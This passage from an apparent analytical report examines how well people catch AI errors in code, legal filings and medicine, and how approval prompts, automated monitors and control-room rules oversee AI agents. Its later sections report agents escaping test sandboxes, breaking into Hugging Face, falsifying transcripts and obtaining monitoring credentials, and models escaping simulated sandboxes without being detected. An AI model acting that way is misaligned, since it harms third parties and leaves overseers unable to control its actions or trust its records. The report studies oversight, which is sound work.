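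### Programmers judging AI-written code

Programmers do little better. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked them to judge AI-written postconditions, which are statements of what should be true after a piece of code runs. They recognized 73.9 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. For one function, 92 percent of participants judged the correct postcondition accurately, but only 10 percent did so for the incorrect one.

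Participants caught 49 percent of the errors (the hit rate) and wrongly rejected 26 percent of the sound postconditions (the false alarm rate). In signal detection terms, that gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6 and a threshold (*c*) of about 0.33, which means they were somewhat reluctant to object. Removing that reluctance would not have helped much. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 62 percent of the errors but wrongly rejected 38 percent of the sound postconditions. They mostly could not tell incorrect postconditions from sound ones, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

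In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants had to accept or reject a proposed code change. They accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was complex. Whether the change was labelled as the work of a person or an AI made no statistically significant difference.

Working developers say they are much warier than the experiment's participants were. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1 percent said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. If doubts remained, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4 percent for a person's. They may well behave this way on their own projects, where they know their colleagues and the code. But they were reporting what they believe they do, and the experiment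 found no such caution.

Many reviewers also lack the knowledge needed to catch a particular error. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They knew the researchers would evaluate security. None produced a fully secure program in either case, and many did not realize that theirs was insecure.

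### Invented cases in court filings

For legal writing, the evidence comes mainly from courts. Lawyers are responsible for the filings they sign. Recently amended rules in some courts, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), require filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited".

Invented cases still end up in court filings. Cronkite News (2025) describes an appeal over a Social Security claim in Arizona in which the judge called 12 of the 19 cited cases "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Three of them were nonexistent cases that named real judges of the district. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes another case, in which the court ordered an attorney to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees.

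Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. An early entry is Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer relied on ChatGPT and cited ten invented cases. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted the US decisions in the database that involved a lawyer. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 10 October.

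None of these counts gives a rate. Charlotin notes that the database does not track overall use of AI in court filings, so nobody knows how many filings the 361 came from. The database also leaves out invented cases that lawyers removed before filing and those that no judge or opponent noticed. Suppose AI put invented cases in the drafts of 1,000 US filings this year, and all the ones that lawyers missed came to light. A count of 361 would then mean that lawyers had caught the problem in 64 percent of those drafts. If there were 100,000 such drafts, the same count would mean they had caught it in 99.6 percent.

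The growth is just as hard to interpret, because more lawyers use AI and judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases. Fake citations can also have causes other than AI. Law360 Canada (2026) found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026 in which courts flagged fake citations, and in 82 of them the court found or presumed that AI was involved.

These records show a kind of failure that the experiments can't. The lawyers who filed invented cases probably skipped the check altogether, whereas the programmers looked and missed something. Simply looking up an invented case is enough to expose it. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because someone has to read it and understand the law. That is still necessary with AI tools that search real legal documents, since a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found that they hallucinate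 at rates of 17 to 33 percent.

### When citations and explanations mislead

Chanda and colleagues' physicians had sources in front of them and were told to judge each one. This is how often they gave up their first answer after seeing a different one from the AI:

| Did any cited source seem to support the AI? | AI right, physician wrong at first | AI wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
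| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When no source seemed to support the AI, the physicians switched to a right answer four times as often as they switched away from one. When a source did seem to support it, they switched in either direction at nearly the same rate. They found the citation persuasive, but it did little to help them tell good advice from bad. The 65 percent is a rough figure because one cell had only 23 decisions. The citations also were not randomly assigned, so the questions where a source seemed to support the AI may have been harder.

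Explanations also don't always clearly help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as a ranked list of five possibilities. Only the step-by-step group was clearly more accurate than the control group, by 12.2 percentage points.

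Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures give this little support. The radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. When it came with little or no reasoning, they followed it 25.0 or 30.6 percent of the time, depending on whether the brief explanation was itself correct. The reasoning may have helped by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. The radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following a wrong first entry 63 to 80 percent of the time, even though doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind.

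In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants trusted the AI most when it gave full explanations, but agreed with it most, 89.2 percent of the time, when it gave only review comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that more explanation may lead people to question the AI. However, trust and agreement don't measure whether participants caught more errors, because reviewers should agree with the AI when its recommendation is right.

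Confidence scores have less evidence behind them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting the parts of the code to which the model had assigned the lowest probability did not change what programmers did. Highlighting the parts most likely to contain errors can direct their attention there. These can be different parts, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong line.

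*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone, which helps explain the mixed results. A citation to a court case makes it easy to check that the case exists, but checking a paragraph of radiological reasoning takes nearly as much expertise as reading the scan.

### A second AI as critic

A company can also have another AI look for errors and give its findings to the reviewer. McAleese and colleagues trained AI critics to do this in 2024, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarizes their results. The critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than people did unaided, and for naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a critic reported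 fewer of these than the critic did alone.

Current AI reviewers still miss most defects on at least one hard test. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested them on known defects in real code changes, and the best found about a third. The main systems tested could not run the code, and systems that can might find more. For one commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, 78.0 percent of comments were useful, but it detected only 8.1 percent of the known defects. A team could not tell from the comments alone how many defects it missed.

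How the reviewer uses the critic's list matters as much. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in a set of small programs and had 29 developers do 72 reviews. The developers worked alone in some reviews and started from a ChatGPT review in others. In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to point out every planted issue but presented as automatic.

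The developers kept 89 percent of ChatGPT's comments and mostly looked at the places it had flagged. They found more minor issues than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones. Even the perfect review saved them no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

A reviewer who is given a critic's list of defects may search less for defects that aren't on it, and so make errors of omission. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches half of all defects, and a critic catches a third. If the reviewer searches just as hard as before and still finds half of the defects the critic missed, together they catch two thirds. If the list makes the reviewer search less and find only a quarter of those defects, together they catch half, which is no better than the reviewer alone. One remedy is to have the reviewer search first and open the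 critic's list afterwards.

ChatGPT has improved a lot since that experiment, and developers may also have become harder to persuade. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that real projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those from people. The contrast between the 16.6 percent and the earlier 89 percent is smaller than it looks, because Tufano's developers only had to leave a comment in a review, whereas adopting a suggestion means changing a working program.

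### What helps people catch errors

Subject knowledge helps people catch AI errors, but even experts miss many of them. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

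Judging a case before seeing the AI's output should protect a reviewer from being led by it, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It is not enough alone, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first and still gave up correct answers. The best test of the order is Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which assigned 70 US clinicians to diagnose cases either before or after seeing an AI's analysis. Those who judged first scored 82 percent and those who saw the AI first scored 85 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

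Judging first may have helped less than it could have, because the clinicians who did so gave the AI their answers before it produced its own, supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI had gone first. So the clinicians often got their own opinion back as confirmation, much as the staff at Marshall heard one diagnosis from several people. For the check to be independent, the reviewer and the AI must each answer before seeing the other's answer.

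**A test or source** is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the thing it checks. Tests that an AI writes for code tend to capture what the program does rather than what its author intended, according to research cited in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, so a faulty program can pass them. Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem aware of this. They put less weight on test coverage for AI-written code, and 55.2 percent said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written code. Judging by the experiment on postconditions, that reasoning will often fail too. Working out the expected results for a few difficult inputs by hand, then running the code on them, is probably safer than relying on AI-written tests or on reasoning alone.

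The effect of time is harder to isolate. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a trial of treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but also took longer, and the extra time may explain part of the gain. Yet in Everett's study, clinicians who saw the AI's output first were slightly faster and no less accurate. How reviewers use their time probably matters more than how much they have.

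The evidence that **feedback on mistakes** helps people catch errors is mostly indirect. The programmers could not tell from their own confidence which of their answers were right, so without feedback they had no way of knowing which judgements to revisit. Partial feedback can also mislead. Dratsch and colleagues made the AI's first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but an AI that was wrong 10 percent of the time would still get ten in a row right about 35 percent of the time, so a good first impression is weak evidence of reliability. Ordinary use creates the same impression. People may also become worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer, as they do with other rare targets.

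### Can a person and an AI beat either alone?

A human check should improve on the AI's own result, but in medicine it often hasn't. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted by Medical Economics, found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. In Everett's trial, both groups using AI beat clinicians without it (75 percent), but neither beat the AI alone (about 87 percent).

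In two of the successes above, people using the AI were also less accurate than the AI alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study reached 82.6 percent accuracy with an AI that was right 87.5 percent of the time. By the published counts, the lung pathologists were right in about 91 percent of their AI-assisted readings, while the AI's predictions were right in nearly 98 percent.

The physicians did know things that the AI did not. In 219 of the 736 dermatology decisions, only one of the two was right at first: the AI in 171 and the physician in 48. Someone who always chose correctly between their answers would have been right in 94 percent of all 736 decisions. The physicians' final answer was right in 141 of the 219, fewer than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. They were weak at choosing between two answers, which is what a reviewer has to do.

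The person and the AI were both wrong on 44 decisions, so choosing between their answers could not have fixed these. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 27. Some questions are hard for both people and AI, so a person is never a fully independent check on an AI.

Combining separate judgements may work better than asking one person to arbitrate. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a study cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), found that groups of people and AI systems were the most accurate. McAleese's critics allow a more practical division of labour. The AI searched the code for bugs, which it did better than people, and a person rejected the false reports. That person can also reject a report of a real bug, just as a controller can dismiss a real leak alarm.

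## Do human approval and monitoring stop AI agents' mistakes?

An AI agent carries out its own decisions, so a mistake such as deleting the wrong files takes effect as soon as the action runs, whereas a wrong diagnosis does no harm until someone acts on it. A person can intervene by approving or rejecting each action beforehand, or by responding to a monitor that tracks the agent's actions.

### Two ways to oversee an agent

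With approval, the software automatically allows actions on a list of harmless ones, such as reading a file, and shows an approval prompt for anything else. The person can allow the action once, allow all similar future actions, or refuse, in which case the agent usually tries something else. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way. In March 2026 it still required approval by default for every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

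With monitoring, the agent keeps working while a monitor watches it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the monitor typically reads both the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that a detection can trigger either an automatic safeguard or a human review. The reviewer has to find out what happened and decide whether to stop the agent. If the reviewer is slow or decides that nothing is wrong, the agent carries on.

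### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93 percent and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *The human in the loop illusion*, took the 93 percent figure as an admission that the human check does not work as designed.

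The approval rate alone can't show that. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9 percent, more than the real users did. A reviewer who refuses 30 of the 1,000 because they wanted the work done differently approves 97 percent, and may still have approved the dangerous one. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also ambiguous, because users would refuse less often if they were paying less attention or if the agent had improved.

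Anthropic reports that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does, so the rejection rates would probably differ even if people read both with equal care.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. The 97 percent therefore covers only the prompts people still see, and many actions have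 no human reviewer.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer checking every action and instead stepping in when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code asks for approval of everything by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting that setting to suit themselves.

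Stepping in when something looks wrong could work better than approving each command, since a person who reads one command at a time may not notice that the whole task is going astray. But it only works while someone is watching. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who keeps three or four sessions running at once and checks in when needed. Operator B1 had about as many pipelines at Marshall. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes people catch, because it also counts interruptions to correct a misunderstanding or change the task.

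Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* covers the same study, which found that the agent paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they are not an independent check because they give no protection when it is confidently wrong.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

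To test whether people notice harmful actions, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and approved prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check it was developing.

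The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89 percent. The published counts also show how often the two agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

The testers refused 15 percent of the commands auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. So the commands auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point.

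Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, with the share falling from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect the vigilance decrement, or testers coming to assume that every prompt was harmless. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Telling whether testers had become more reluctant to object or had stopped reading would require figures on how often they refused safe commands.

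The testers had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since the article announces that auto mode will replace the prompts. Even so, the true catch rate would have to be several times higher than the measured one for approval prompts to be a dependable safeguard. Human approval was also least reliable where it mattered most, because developers often see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

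### What replaced the prompts

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It uses an AI model to monitor the agent, checking each action that isn't on the safe list before the agent takes it. The model first makes a quick decision. If that decision is to block the action, the model reviews the case again with written reasoning before making a final decision.

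Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The quick check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second look cut this to 0.4 percent. But the second look also let through some actions that the quick check would have stopped. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the quick check alone missed 6.6 percent and the full system missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

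In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The staff at Marshall made a similar mistake when they noticed a warning sign but accepted a harmless explanation for it.

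To guard against this, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanation of why an action is safe. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions did worse. At Marshall, by contrast, the people who were supposed to question the diagnosis heard it from the analyst before they had looked at the pressure history.

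Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode with invented attacks. Auto mode missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against expecting the same rate in ordinary use.

It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and both figures are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged more harmless auto mode sessions, the 2.4 percent figure would fall without any improvement in safety.

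When auto mode flags and blocks an action, the agent normally has to find a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent asks for permission. Having people review every flag would require a large staff. If a company's agents took a million harmless actions a day, a false flag rate of 0.4 percent would mean 4,000 false flags. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days.

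Other developers have made similar changes. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can pass approvals to a separate reviewing agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the engineer with several sessions goes back to manual review for work that affects other teams. Reserving prompts for these cases should make each prompt more informative. But the experiment did not test people who see only a few important prompts, so we don't know how much better they would do.

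### Does switching off prompts normalize deviance?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to AI, arguing that companies come to trust unreliable outputs because nothing bad has happened yet. The settings figures partly fit this pattern. Approval prompts interrupt the work, approving them nearly always turns out fine, and a growing number of users let the agent run without them.

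But a programmer who turns off prompts on a personal project has broken no rule. The phrase fits better when an employer relies on the prompts as a check. According to Anthropic, approval fatigue at the payroll company Gusto was pushing engineers towards bypassing permission checks until Gusto adopted auto mode. The engineer with several sessions said that colleagues hated approving prompts, but that the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. Managers at such companies could easily believe that people were reviewing actions when they were not, just as Enbridge's managers believed that no one would pump into a rupture for more than ten minutes.

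Anthropic's change of default moved the official standard, as happened at NASA, but the company tested the old and new checks on commands it knew to be dangerous. A long record of sessions without an accident could not have provided that evidence. Vaughan's readers would worry if the company loosened the checks further because nothing had gone wrong under the new default.

There is also a good argument that fewer prompts can be safer. A sandbox is a restricted environment that cuts the agent off from other systems. For example, the agent may be able to change only copies of files and have no internet access. Most mistakes there are harmless or reversible, so nobody needs to approve each step. The person sees a prompt only when the agent asks for access to something outside the sandbox, and those prompts deserve attention. The sandbox's restrictions are also just as effective after 50 requests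 as they were at the start.

Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but says they take a lot of upkeep. Someone has to configure each new tool, and an agent that needs the internet or the host computer can't stay fully isolated. Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies tightened their restrictions quickly after several agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. A sandbox reduces the need for human checks only while it keeps the agent contained, and someone still has to notice when it fails.

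### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

The most serious of those failures began in OpenAI's research systems. In July 2026, its agents were taking a test of hacking ability inside sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from each other and the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

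The response by OpenAI's staff was outside the scope of that investigation, so this part of the story comes from the company itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board |
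| 27 June | A security alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to the hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared server | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and fixed the known weakness; testing resumed on 7 July |
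| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Staff stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff advised against stopping the test. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

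Hindsight matters less for some warnings than for others. In late May, a message board used by a few agents might have looked like a curiosity. By 27 June, the responders had correctly traced the alert and knew that agents were using the board to move through the network. It may have reassured them that the activity came from a hacking test, where some hacking was expected. If so, this true explanation played the same role as column separation did at Marshall, accounting for the alarm without showing that the situation was safe.

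On 5 July the staff knew that agents had taken over a server, and they shut it down. They handled the restart less well, fixing the weakness they had found and resuming testing two days later, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the message board. Responders had found the board on 27 June, so either the leaders hadn't been told about it or they didn't see why it mattered. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and they soon built a new board and found other weaknesses.

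How OpenAI classified the problem may have contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as agents resorting to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team that finds a hole will close it, but the team is more likely to expect the agents to look for another if it also asks why they were looking for the first.

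As at Marshall, an outside party supplied the missing information. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI had found the credentials through its own alert on 19 July, so its monitoring did eventually work, but about a week after the break-in.

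### New rules for responding to flags

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had focused on coding agents inside the company more than on research systems like this one. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

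OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, much as Enbridge's specialists found the rupture on a simulator once they knew where it was. A page might not have stopped the test anyway, since the alert on 27 June reached people within a day and they let the test continue.

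It is hard to say whether the new 30-minute rule would have changed that decision. The alert was correct, so staff could not honestly have called it false, and under the rule they would have had to pause. But someone who thought scanning the network was normal for a hacking test might have dismissed it anyway. The rule will work best if staff can call an alert false only when the agents did not do what it describes, even if someone has found a reason for the behavior.

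Staff lost weeks because they let the tests continue, or resume, after seeing evidence of trouble. Reaction speed was not the main problem in July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July and first ran commands there about eleven and a half hours later, so pausing the test within half an hour of the first sign would have left plenty of time.

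During one of AISI's own hacking tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests and strengthened its security before resuming most of them. One of the three changes it had promised was to monitor tests in real time. Reviewing the records afterwards can explain an incident, but it happens too late to stop one.

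### When the monitor stays silent

All of these rules depend on the monitor flagging a problem. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, said, speaking personally, that oversight was "pretty decent" and that AI systems that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught. The events at OpenAI do not quite contradict this, because the agents discussed their plans at length in writing, and a suitable monitor could probably have detected them if it had been running.

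That advantage may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected. One of these properties is that models used to need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less evidence to check when the model can solve such problems without writing any.

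AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. The figure was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for the newest model tested. Mythos refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The tests used a pre-release version of Mythos without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitors useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

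A person who reviews flags cannot make up for these misses, because they never see the actions the monitor fails to flag. Even if they caught every harmful action that was flagged, the combined system would still let through nearly half of the attempts. A company can measure this only by planting harmful actions, as Anthropic did with its prompts, and counting how many get past both the monitor and the reviewer.

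The records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, because the agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would read them. Sabin reports that agents also gained access to credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Unlike the oil in a pipeline, an agent can deliberately change the readings that its monitor relies on. The monitor therefore needs a record that the agent cannot alter, and the people running the monitor have to check that it has one.

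Even an accurate record may be too long to read. Reading the 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, and the transcripts were longer still. The outside investigators, who were examining how people had lost track of AI agents, had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents. They described these agents as "often-unreliable" and could check their work only in part.

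## Which control room rules carry over to reviewing AI agents?

A company that has people review AI agents can borrow procedures from the US control room rule, 49 CFR 195.446. The rule requires pipeline companies to define who has authority, check the information on controllers' screens, record handovers, manage alarms and train for rare faults. How closely to copy it depends partly on whether it has prevented spills.

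### Did the control room rule work?

When PHMSA issued the rule, it expected net benefits of about $6 million over ten years, according to the Federal Register (2009). The cleanup at Marshall cost more than $767 million, so a spill a hundredth as expensive would cost more than the whole forecast gain. Whether the rule was worth having could depend on one or two spills, and ten years of accident statistics might not be enough to tell.

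The rule's effect could be tested fairly directly, though. In the 2012 leak detection study, control rooms were the first to notice about 17 percent of liquid releases along pipeline routes, based on reports filed between January 2010 and July 2012. The rule's main duties on alarms and training became binding on 1 August 2012, according to the eCFR, so that figure can serve as a baseline. Repeating the count for recent years would show whether control rooms now notice a larger share. Better leak detection software could also raise the share, but if it were still 17 percent, it would be hard to argue that the rule had done much.

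PHMSA's enforcement records show more about how control rooms fail. *Enforcement Update* (Dyck, Grant and Hwang, 2017) examined 79 violations from 2010 to 2016 that caused or worsened an accident, or allegedly did so. Nineteen involved control rooms, including 17 of the 28 violations that made an accident worse. Nearly all the control room violations were classed as alarm management, a broad category that included failing to act and failing to notify emergency staff. In 11 of the 17 alarm management cases, staff had not followed their company's written procedures.

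Control room errors mostly added to the damage from leaks that had other causes, and having a procedure was often not enough. The figures can't show whether the rule reduced such errors, because they start before companies had to comply, they cover only violations linked to accidents, and PHMSA had not finalized them.

Routine inspections tend to test paperwork and knowledge. *Pipeline Safety Violation Trends* (Sauceda, 2025) reports that Texas inspectors cited liquid pipeline companies 19 times in 2023 and 18 times in 2024 for lacking records that showed compliance with the control room rule. A missing record may mean that nobody did the work, or only that nobody wrote it down. An inspector for the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission (2024) marked one company satisfactory on whether its controllers knew their pressure limits, after discussing with a controller how they would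 respond to high-pressure alarms. Checking this knowledge is useful, but it doesn't ensure compliance, since Enbridge's staff broke the ten-minute limit despite knowing about it.

Fines are unlikely to change much either. PHMSA's fines normally total $8 million to $10 million a year, according to an AP report cited by Offshore (2026). A company's share of that won't persuade it to change if the cost of another spill like Marshall doesn't.

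The Huntington Beach spill is the most awkward case for the rule, because Beta Offshore was already subject to it. PHMSA later alleged five breaches of the control room rule, which the NTSB summarizes:

| Duty | What PHMSA alleged |
|---|---|
| Record shift changes | Controllers did not document them |
| Limit working hours | The day controller worked 22.5 hours and returned 2.5 hours later |
| Define who may direct a controller | A superintendent without that authority told the controller to put the leak detection system into "sleep" mode, which disables it |
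| Teach staff about fatigue | Beta did not do so |
| Train controllers for their role | Beta gave no training on several abnormal conditions at once, or with the colleagues controllers would work with |

Beta's parent company, Amplify, was contesting the findings in October 2023 and denied any violation. The NTSB's account gives the long shift as 18 hours, not 22.5. If PHMSA is broadly right, the company was not carrying out the duties, so the spill is poor evidence against them and much better evidence that a company can be subject to such a rule for nine years without changing what happens in its control room.

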